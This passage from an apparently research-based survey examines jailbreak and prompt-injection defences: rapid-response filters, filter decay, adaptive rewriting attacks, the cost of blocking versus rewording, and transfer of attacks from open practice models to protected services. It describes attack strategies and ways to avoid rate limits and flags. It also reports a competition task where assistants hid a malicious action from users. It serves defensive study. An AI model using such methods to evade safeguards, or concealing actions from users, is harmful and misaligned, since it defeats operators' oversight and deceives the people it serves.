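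The hash and pattern results follow directly from the rules. The last two columns are expectations, because they depend on the model, the threshold and the training examples. The final row is an ordinary cooking question with no pretence. A closeness filter may block it because it shares a subject with the recorded sentence. A classifier also trained on harmless cooking questions is more likely to let it through.

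### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) tested how well a service could block a jailbreak strategy after seeing it work once. The paper assumed that the operator could recognise a successful jailbreak from the model's answer, but only after the user had received it.

The test covered six strategies. PAIR rewrites a prompt repeatedly, and Crescendo works towards the request gradually. The other four hide the request in a document or code, write it in a cipher, ask for a warning instead of a refusal, or fill the prompt with examples of a model complying. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a variant that the defence would not see in advance, such as a different cipher or a longer set of examples.

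The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a filter model that reads incoming prompts. Before updating the defence, the researchers had another model try 1,000 times per strategy to write a variation on the recorded attack, aimed at a different harmful request. They then compared five ways of using the variations.

| Method | How it uses the recorded attacks and variations | How well it carried over to altered versions |
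|---|---|---|
| Patterns | A model writes a text pattern for each one, and revises it if it misses the attack or matches a harmless prompt | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Closeness of meaning | A simple classifier learns to separate their vectors from those of harmless prompts | Much worse than on the original strategies |
| Similar examples | The filter model reads the five most similar attacks before it judges a prompt | Somewhat worse |
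| Retrained filter | The filter model receives further training on them | Somewhat worse, but still the best of the five |
| Added reminder | A model writes a short text that the service appends to similar prompts | Sometimes better than on the originals |

After retraining on one recorded example per strategy, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3.2% if the attacker had altered it.

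Patterns also did well on the original strategies, with a reduction of more than 15-fold after one example. They were weak on altered versions, as one would expect from the cooking example, because an altered attack may not contain the words that the pattern requires.

When the retrained filter was trained on copies of the recorded attack alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across the original and altered versions. Training it on the full set of machine-written variations lowered that to about 1.3%. The variations helped the pattern and closeness filters less, with success rates falling by roughly half. Some variations no longer worked as attacks, but the method could tolerate these mistakes.

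All five methods made the service refuse more harmless prompts. Retraining had the smallest effect, because the researchers set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level. The harmless prompts came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate ones removed. The filter had trained on prompts from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle prompts from a toxicologist or a security researcher.

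*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted rapid response in its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards, a stricter internal standard for its more capable models, and that OpenAI has proposed similar systems.

### How quickly a filter goes out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a filter works over time if the operator doesn't update it. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, then trained a filter on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

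Weekly retraining nearly eliminated this decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. After the first month, the retrained filter learned from its own verdicts on each week's prompts and needed no human labels. Having people label every prompt would have given the same result.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly and the filter already classified nearly all of them correctly. In another test, the researchers labelled only the first week and allowed a false positive rate of 0.3%. The filter then caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when it retrained on its own verdicts every week. When it retrained every two months, it caught 95.5%, no better than if it never retrained.

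The low miss rates partly reflect how often people reuse the same jailbreaks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for their favourites. The researchers combined each prompt with different harmful requests, so each prompt appeared about 40 times on average. That is realistic for people who copy popular prompts, but the study explicitly assumes that attackers don't adapt to the filter.

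### Attackers who keep rewriting

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in October 2025 included four filters against prompt injection. Three are small classifiers trained on known attacks and harmless text, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The table shows the results when each filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rewriting attack could use up to 800 queries per target, and the median counts only the targets it broke.

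| Filter | Success of fixed attacks | Success of rewritten attacks | Median queries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Among the filters, PIGuard shows most clearly how testing only on fixed attacks can mislead. It stopped all of the fixed attacks, but fewer than a third of the rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the attack success rate even more against Prompt Sandwiching, which isn't a filter.

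The filters did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5. But the two filters that slowed the attack most also cut the share of harmless tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Few customers would accept that loss to make an attacker send 46 queries instead of 13.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 jailbreaks on nine models. It tested which attacks a filter of this kind catches, using an earlier version of PromptGuard both alone and together with seven other defences.

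| Attack | Success with no added defence | With PromptGuard | With all eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA: searches for additions to a human-written template | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM: a role-play prompt copied from a website | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR: rewrites the whole prompt | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP: tries many rewritings and drops the weak ones | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| Translation into Zulu | 30% | 29% | 4% |

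Without a filter, LAA was the strongest attack and succeeded on every question against some models, including DeepSeek-V3. PromptGuard reduced LAA's success rate to zero because all LAA prompts are built from the same template. PAIR and TAP start from the request itself and have no template for a filter to detect.

The 16% and 19% that survived all eight defences overstate the success of PAIR and TAP, because some of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions needed no jailbreak. Models readily answer requests for political campaign material, for example, and they answered an average of 42% of the questions with no jailbreak and no added defence. The contrast with LAA is still informative, because the filter blocked LAA's prompts even when they contained these easy questions.

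### Why both sets of results can be true

Peng and colleagues let the defender update its filter in response to attacks, but the attacker could not adapt. They chose the altered attacks in advance and tried each one once against an updated filter. Nasr and colleagues instead gave the attacker hundreds of queries against a filter that never changed.

The formula for repeated attempts shows how a filter can do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second. If an altered attack succeeds 3.2% of the time after retraining, an attacker has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts and a 96% chance in 100. The real figures would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but a few dozen attempts can easily cancel out a 15-fold reduction in the success rate per attempt.

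*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) suggests that having more attempts can help an attacker more than reading the replies and working out what went wrong. The paper tests defences that add safety instructions to the prompt or check the answer, first with fixed prompts and then against an automated attacker with ten attempts per request. Attack success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher with the automated attacker.

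They then hid the model's replies from the attacker for 100 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and told it only that each attempt had failed. Against their strongest defence, fixed prompts succeeded on 11 requests, the attacker without replies on 41 and the attacker with replies on 48. The difference between 41 and 48 could be chance. If the same holds for larger models, making refusals less informative would help less than limiting attempts. But this attacker had only ten tries, and feedback matters much more in a long search against a strong filter.

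Fixed tests can also fail to show which defence is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, two of the defences let through similar shares of the fixed prompts, 8% and 7%. Against the attacker with ten attempts, the first let through 16% and the second 31%.

A filter can fail without any rewriting if the attack is unfamiliar enough. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, attacked PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. Known injections succeeded 8% of the time. Seven new templates, which disguised the injection as routine information, raised the success rate to 72%, and automated rewriting then raised it to only 75.5%.

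The researchers' own defence, the Sanitizer, held up better. It rewrites the outside material to remove any instructions, so it doesn't have to identify the attack's exact wording. Known injections never succeeded against it, but combining the new templates with rewritten attacks raised the success rate to 30%.

### The race between blocking and rewriting

On a real service both sides keep moving. The operator records attacks and updates the filter while attackers look for replacements. The harm from one working prompt is then

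harm per prompt = uses per day × days until blocked.

If people use a jailbreak 200 times a day and the operator blocks it after five days, they get 1,000 uses out of it. Blocking it after one day cuts that to 200.

Blocking a prompt helps only if attackers can't replace it immediately. If the operator takes T days to block a prompt and attackers then need G days to find another, attackers have a working prompt for T/(T + G) of the time.

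| Time attackers need for a new prompt | Blocked after 5 days | Blocked after 1 day | Blocked after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% | 99% | 80% |
| 1 day | 83% | 50% | 4% |
| 10 days | 33% | 9% | 0.4% |

If attackers need ten days, cutting the delay from five days to one reduces total use over a month from 2,000 to about 550, and the operator has to record about 2.7 prompts a month instead of two. If attackers need only 15 minutes, the same cut prevents about 50 of 6,000 uses, and the operator has to record 30 prompts a month instead of six. At $50 per review, preventing those 50 uses costs an extra $1,200.

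Attackers who prepare replacement prompts in advance can switch to a new one as soon as the operator blocks the last. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 reusable prompts from one automated search. If the operator blocked one a day and no block caught any of the others, the supply would last more than four months.

Faster blocking can also make new prompts unprofitable. If each use is worth w to the attacker, r is the number of uses per day and a new prompt costs V, the attacker loses money when the operator blocks it in fewer than

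V/(w × r) days.

Suppose an attacker uses a jailbreak 200 times a day and gains ten cents each time, or $20 a day. If a new jailbreak costs $58, FAR.AI's estimate for Grok 4.5, the operator has to block it within 2.9 days to keep the attacker from recovering that cost. If it costs $278, the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the operator has almost two weeks. But if the attacker can reword the old prompt for 50 cents, the operator has only 36 minutes.

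A signature that covers many rewordings gives the operator more time. If it lowers the success rate of altered prompts by 93.6%, as the retrained filter did, the attacker has to try about 16 times as many rewordings for each one that works. That raises the price from 50 cents to about $8 and extends the deadline from 36 minutes to more than nine hours. The roughly 15 failures would also trigger flags, so a service that suspends accounts after three flags would suspend five of the attacker's accounts. At $1 each, those accounts would add $5 to the price.

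These figures are only illustrative, but they show why it can be better to spend a day on a broad signature than an hour on a narrow one. A narrow signature is still worthwhile when thousands of people copy the same public prompt, since most of them won't reword it.

The delay includes the time the operator needs to notice the attack. A prompt that spreads on a forum soon produces many harmful answers for the operator to find, but the operator may never notice a private prompt that one person uses three times. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, where each failure does little damage. It offers much less protection when a single answer could cause a disaster, because the operator has nothing to record until an attack succeeds.

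### False alarms from a growing list

Every new signature is another chance to block a harmless prompt. If each of N signatures wrongly matches a share f of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, together they block a share

1 − (1 − f)^N.

If each signature blocks one in a million harmless prompts by mistake, 1,000 signatures would block 0.1% of them and 10,000 would block 1%. A service that handles ten million harmless prompts a day would then block 10,000 of them a day with the smaller set and almost 100,000 with the larger. The true totals would be lower, because similar signatures tend to block the same harmless prompts.

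Testing each signature separately isn't enough to keep a long list from blocking too many harmless prompts. If a new pattern matches none of 6,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.05%. That might be tolerable for one pattern, but 1,000 such patterns with independent mistakes would block 39% of harmless prompts. The operator therefore has to test the whole list together and retire signatures that no longer catch anything. Exact hashes add very few false positives.

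With a retrained classifier, the operator can hold the false positive rate steady by adjusting one threshold, as Peng and colleagues did. Covering more attacks may then increase missed attacks rather than false positives. The average false positive rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that detectors often flag harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for can be flagged for the same reason.

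Attackers can cause false alarms on purpose, as they could with automatic antivirus signatures. Huang and colleagues found that planted reports making up 1% of the training data could make a retrained filter block every harmless multiple-choice question.

### Attacks that nobody has recorded

A filter trained on old attacks may not recognise a new kind. Piet and colleagues tested a filter that they retrained weekly on two types of automated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. It caught 99.7% of the familiar jailbreaks, but only 10% of the effective attacks of one missing type and 14% of the other.

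They also built a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten others in turn, each about a different kind of harm. If the altered prompts produce at least five kinds of harmful answer, the monitor classes the original as a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% of the effective attacks of one unfamiliar type and 79% of the other.

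The monitor would be a poor way to block prompts, because it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones and runs only after the model has answered. It is better suited to finding new attacks for the filter to learn from, so that the filter can adapt to them sooner. It also misses jailbreaks written for one specific request, because they stop working when the request changes.

Another option is to check every answer before the user sees it, whatever the prompt looked like. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection, but it passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then protected every prompt and had the model review its own answers. Adding the review cut the attack success rate on Qwen from 18.3% to 9.7% for fixed prompts, but an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded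 on 45% of requests.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector that learns what harmless prompts look like, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It checks whether a prompt's internal representation stays close to those of harmless prompts across the model's layers. It caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2. On Vicuna it caught 85% of attacks that the researchers optimised against it with full access to the model and the detector, which customers of a hosted service don't have. An older detector caught almost none of the attacks optimised against it under the same conditions.

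The detector's weakness is that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. On a service with ten million harmless prompts a day, it would flag 500,000, 100 times as many as the newest Constitutional Classifiers would at the rate in Anthropic's trial. An operator could use the detector to choose prompts for a slower second check, but not to block users.

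## Can attackers do their searching on another model?

An attacker can avoid a service's limits by developing a prompt on another model and then using it on the service, which researchers call a transfer attack. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer and send it as many prompts as they like without risking an account. If the finished prompt also works on the protected service, the operator sees one query from an account with a clean record, because the earlier attempts used none of the service's budget and raised no flags there.

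An attacker who only wants an answer may not need to transfer an attack to the protected model, because the practice model may already have given the answer. FAR.AI made a similar point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Transfer matters more when the protected model is much more capable than the practice model, or when the attacker plants a prompt injection for a model that the victim chose.

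### The Gray Swan competition

The best evidence on whether attacks transfer between models comes from a prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition ran for three weeks, with 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. The assistant used tools such as a shopping service in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a screen in eight. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant also hid it from the user. In one, a user asked for a five-star product review, and the attacker had to get the assistant to post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted five stars.

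The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't choose the one with the weakest reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people. A model's general ability hardly predicted how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

### What happened when successful attacks met other models

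Dziemian and colleagues then chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They tried each attack once on every model that could run the scenario, including two models that hadn't been in the competition.

| Model attacked | Success in the competition | Attempts per success | Success of ready-made attacks | Ready-made attacks per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
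| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 | 45% | 2 |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8% | 21 | 30% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 | 2.5% | 40 |

For each of these models, ready-made attacks needed only a fifth or a sixth as many attempts per success. An attacker would need about two attempts to break Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few for any practical limit to prevent. Opus 4.5 would take about 40, so if a service flagged every failure and suspended accounts after three flags, the attacker would lose 13 accounts before succeeding.

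Even 40 tries is too low an estimate for an attacker who has practised only on other models, because the collection includes 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5. At least half of the attacks on Claude models worked again on the same model, so about 22 of the 67 successes on Opus 4.5 probably came from those 44. The remaining attacks would then have succeeded at most 1.7% of the time, or about once in 59 tries.

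The results depend heavily on where an attack came from.

| Attacks that had broken | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

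Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, was the easiest target for ready-made attacks. An attacker can practise on it for free, but none of the attacks developed on it worked on Opus 4.5. They worked much better on other weak models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that only attacks exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions can beat strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weak models.

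The best model to practise on, Opus 4.5, is therefore one that attackers can reach only through a service with its own limits. Participants also needed about 200 attempts per success on Opus 4.5, compared with 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attacker interested only in Gemini would do better to attack it directly. Practising on Opus 4.5 makes more sense for an attacker who wants to reuse the result on many services.

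### How much of this is due to the competition's design?

The 44% to 81% range probably overstates how well attacks on Opus 4.5 transfer. Participants could switch models freely, so someone who had already broken several models could try the same attack on Opus 4.5. If it worked, it entered the test as an Opus 4.5 attack even though it had already worked on other models. The successful attacks on Opus 4.5 also came from only 13 of the 37 main scenarios. If those scenarios are easy to attack on every model, attacks from them will look unusually transferable.

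Unreliable attacks can make transfer look rarer than it is. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the model they had originally broken, and each had only one try, so some failed transfers may reflect bad luck rather than a difference between models. But this can't explain the result for Qwen3 VL, because attacks found on it worked again on it about as often as attacks found on the stronger models worked again on those models. The evidence that weak practice models don't help against Opus 4.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that attacks that broke Opus 4.5 work on nearly every other model.

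The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters. On a real service, a transferred attack may have to get past a filter that the practice model didn't have.

### What predicts transfer?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that how strongly a jailbreak works on one model, and how similar that model is internally to a second, help predict whether the jailbreak will also work on the second. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every prompt ten times. An automated grader scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or useless reply, to 1, for a detailed harmful one. A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers.

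To measure similarity, the researchers gave each pair of models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal vectors in each model. The similarity of the two models is

neighbours found in both models / neighbours found in either model.

If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for each prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 33%.

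The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, although it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. The relationship was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, a jailbreak counted as successful if the best of ten answers scored at least 0.5, so an attacker who sends the prompt once would succeed less often.

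*New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026), a study of attacks that combine images and text, also supports the idea that attacks transfer better between similar models. Attacks worked better when the researchers chose a plausible open stand-in for each closed model, from the same developer where possible, than when they paired models at random.

### Training a better stand-in with harmless questions

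An attacker can also make a practice model more like the target. Angell and colleagues collected a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a practice model from another family to imitate them. They never sent the target a harmful request. To preserve the practice model's ability to refuse, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data.

They did this for three pairs of models, and each time both existing jailbreaks and new ones optimised on the practice model transferred better. Training Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B raised their similarity from 28% to 42%. In the earlier example, that would mean sharing about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of about 44.

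A cap on flags wouldn't stop this preparation, because all the questions are harmless. A rate limit would slow it, but not by much for an attacker with several accounts. At 1,000 queries a day, collecting 52,000 answers would take 52 account-days, compared with 660 for the 660,000-query search against a deployed filter. Fewer answers might be enough, since similarity rose quickly at the start of training and then levelled off.

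The companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude collected more than 16 million exchanges, about 300 times as many as this experiment used. A model trained on those answers might also be useful for practicing attacks on Claude, whether or not its makers intended that. Efforts to detect copying could therefore make transfer attacks harder too.

But imitating a model's harmless answers doesn't reproduce a separate filter. To imitate the filter, an attacker would need examples of what it blocks, and collecting those would trigger flags. Angell and colleagues recommend external filters partly because training a model to refuse doesn't remove the weaknesses it shares with similar models. They tested only open models, so their experiment doesn't show how well 52,000 answers would work against a leading commercial model.

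### When transfer fails

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) helps explain why some attacks don't transfer between models. It distinguishes attacks that change the text a model receives from attacks that change the model's internal representation of that text. Two models can respond to text in the same way while representing it differently, so an attack on the text can work on both, but an attack on the representation usually works on only one.

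They prove this in a simple case. Suppose a model turns input x into a representation φ(x) and calculates its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. A second model rotates every representation and adjusts its weights to match, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to x then has the same effect on both models' outputs. But if an attacker adds the same δ to both models' representations, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q describes the rotation.

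If the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers, the strongest attack on the first model keeps an average of about

√(2/(πH))

of its effect on the second. With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the defender as the attacker. Real models don't differ by a random rotation, but Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. When they optimised an attack on the internal representations of one language model, it almost never worked on others. Text attacks did transfer, although the success rate of a single attack could range from 0% to 100% across targets.

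Customers of a hosted service can't change its model's internal representations directly, but they can often upload images. Gupta and colleagues argue that models built by attaching an image reader to a language model treat an image more like an internal change than like text. This could explain why image jailbreaks have transferred poorly between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), images optimised on a small Qwen model barely affected GPT-5, which gave harmful answers 24% of the time without the attack and 26% with it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to the large difference in size between the Qwen model and its targets.

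Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied nonsense strings that make a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. They generated 10,000 of these suffixes for each of four open models. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in such models, which is the difference between a model's average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. If v is this direction, a is the representation of the request alone and a′ is its representation with the suffix, then

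push = a · v − a′ · v.

In all four models, suffixes that pushed a request further from what the model normally refuses were more likely to work on requests they had not been optimised for. How similar the new request was in meaning to the original mattered much less. A filter that looks for the subject of the original request could therefore miss the same suffix attached to a request about something else.

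Ball and colleagues also saw an asymmetry like the one in the competition. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Knowing what makes suffixes transfer strengthened the attack only modestly. When the researchers changed the search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best.

### From the suffixes of 2023 to the models of 2026

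Suffixes first made transfer between models a serious concern for chatbots. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) recount in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that in 2023 Zou and colleagues used the GCG attack to develop suffixes on Vicuna models, then tried them on commercial chatbots. The suffixes succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's Bard, 46% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT, which may help explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable.

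Newer models resist such suffixes better. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved suffix from Vicuna still succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Other kinds of prompt transfer more widely. The most transferable attack in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average.

In *JailBound* (2026), prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, succeeded least often on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, more often on Gemini, and most often on several open models. They worked 50.2% of the time on the smallest Llama 3.2 model but 37.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B, which is more closely related to Qwen2.5-14B. Similarity between the two models isn't enough to predict success if some targets resist attacks better than others.

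In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed against a single open model still worked at high rates, unchanged, on closed frontier models. This is the main counterexample to the idea that open models are poor for practice. Attacks developed on smaller open models were much less successful against the largest open model, so the quality of the practice model matters more than whether it is open. Open models may become more useful for practice as they get better at refusing.

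Transfer is especially useful for prompt injection, since the attacker may never be able to query the victim's assistant. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, developed deceptive pop-ups on Qwen3-VL-8B, with at most ten rounds of testing for each page and defence. They tried the pages on two other open models protected by the same defences. The attacks succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the model and how it controlled the browser.

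This doesn't show that the ten rounds of practice were responsible. The untuned pages already succeeded about 90% of the time on the undefended practice model, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how those pages did on the other two models with each defence. All three models were small, so the result is more relevant to someone running a small open assistant than to a user of Opus 4.5.

An attacker can combine searching on another model with querying the target. Hayase and colleagues used a local model to shortlist promising changes to a prompt, then sent only the shortlist to the target. Even a poor local model can save queries, as long as it discards bad candidates more often than good ones. Using the target's replies also let the researchers make GPT-3.5 produce specific harmful text, which attacks developed entirely on other models had failed to do.

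### One template, nine models

Transfer can also help defenders, because they need to recognise a prompt only once even if it works on many services. Dziemian and colleagues converted the successful attacks into vectors and linked those with similar meanings. They found five groups of near-identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios each. The largest group contained 63 versions of one template, all submitted by one person. The template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

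The versions were so similar that a closeness filter with one of them on record might have caught most of the others. If the company that first saw the template had shared it, the other developers could have blocked it before anyone used it on their models.

Suppose people use such a template 200 times a day on each of nine services, and each operator takes five days on average to notice. Working separately, the operators would allow about 9,000 uses. If they notice independently and each is equally likely to do so at any moment, the first will notice after about 13 hours on average. If that operator blocks the template immediately and the other eight receive and apply the record a day later, the total falls to about 2,600.

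This approach has limits. The competition's five groups together contained 117 attacks, less than 5% of the number in the transfer test. Attackers on a real service might reword a template that worked, but participants had no reason to because they faced no signature filter. A mistaken or deliberately planted record would also cause false alarms at every company that used it.

### What companies share

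Some sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, confirms that members have shared "jailbreak repositories". It doesn't report how many jailbreaks these contain, how quickly members exchange them or how many attacks members have blocked as a result.

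The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that members may use shared information only for safety and security, which includes improving defences against known attacks. It also warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Too many reports without context would also be a burden. The Forum plans to include other leading AI companies, but the developers of Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi weren't among the six members in the first phase.

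Companies with the strongest models have the least to gain from exchanging attack records equally. In the competition, attacks developed against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so records of them would be valuable to every other developer. Anthropic would gain much less from records of attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full collection only to the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI and Meta therefore wouldn't receive the attacks submitted against Opus 4.5, which transferred best.

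Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that the Forum's members also share information about rivals that copy their models by collecting answers. If copying produces better practice models, sharing this information also helps against transfer attacks.

Two proposals from later in 2026 could extend sharing. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange for threats involving AI agents. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale would consider how much dangerous capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. This could help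 companies decide which records to send first, since the scale should rank a template that one person can reuse on nine models above a prompt that worked once on one model.
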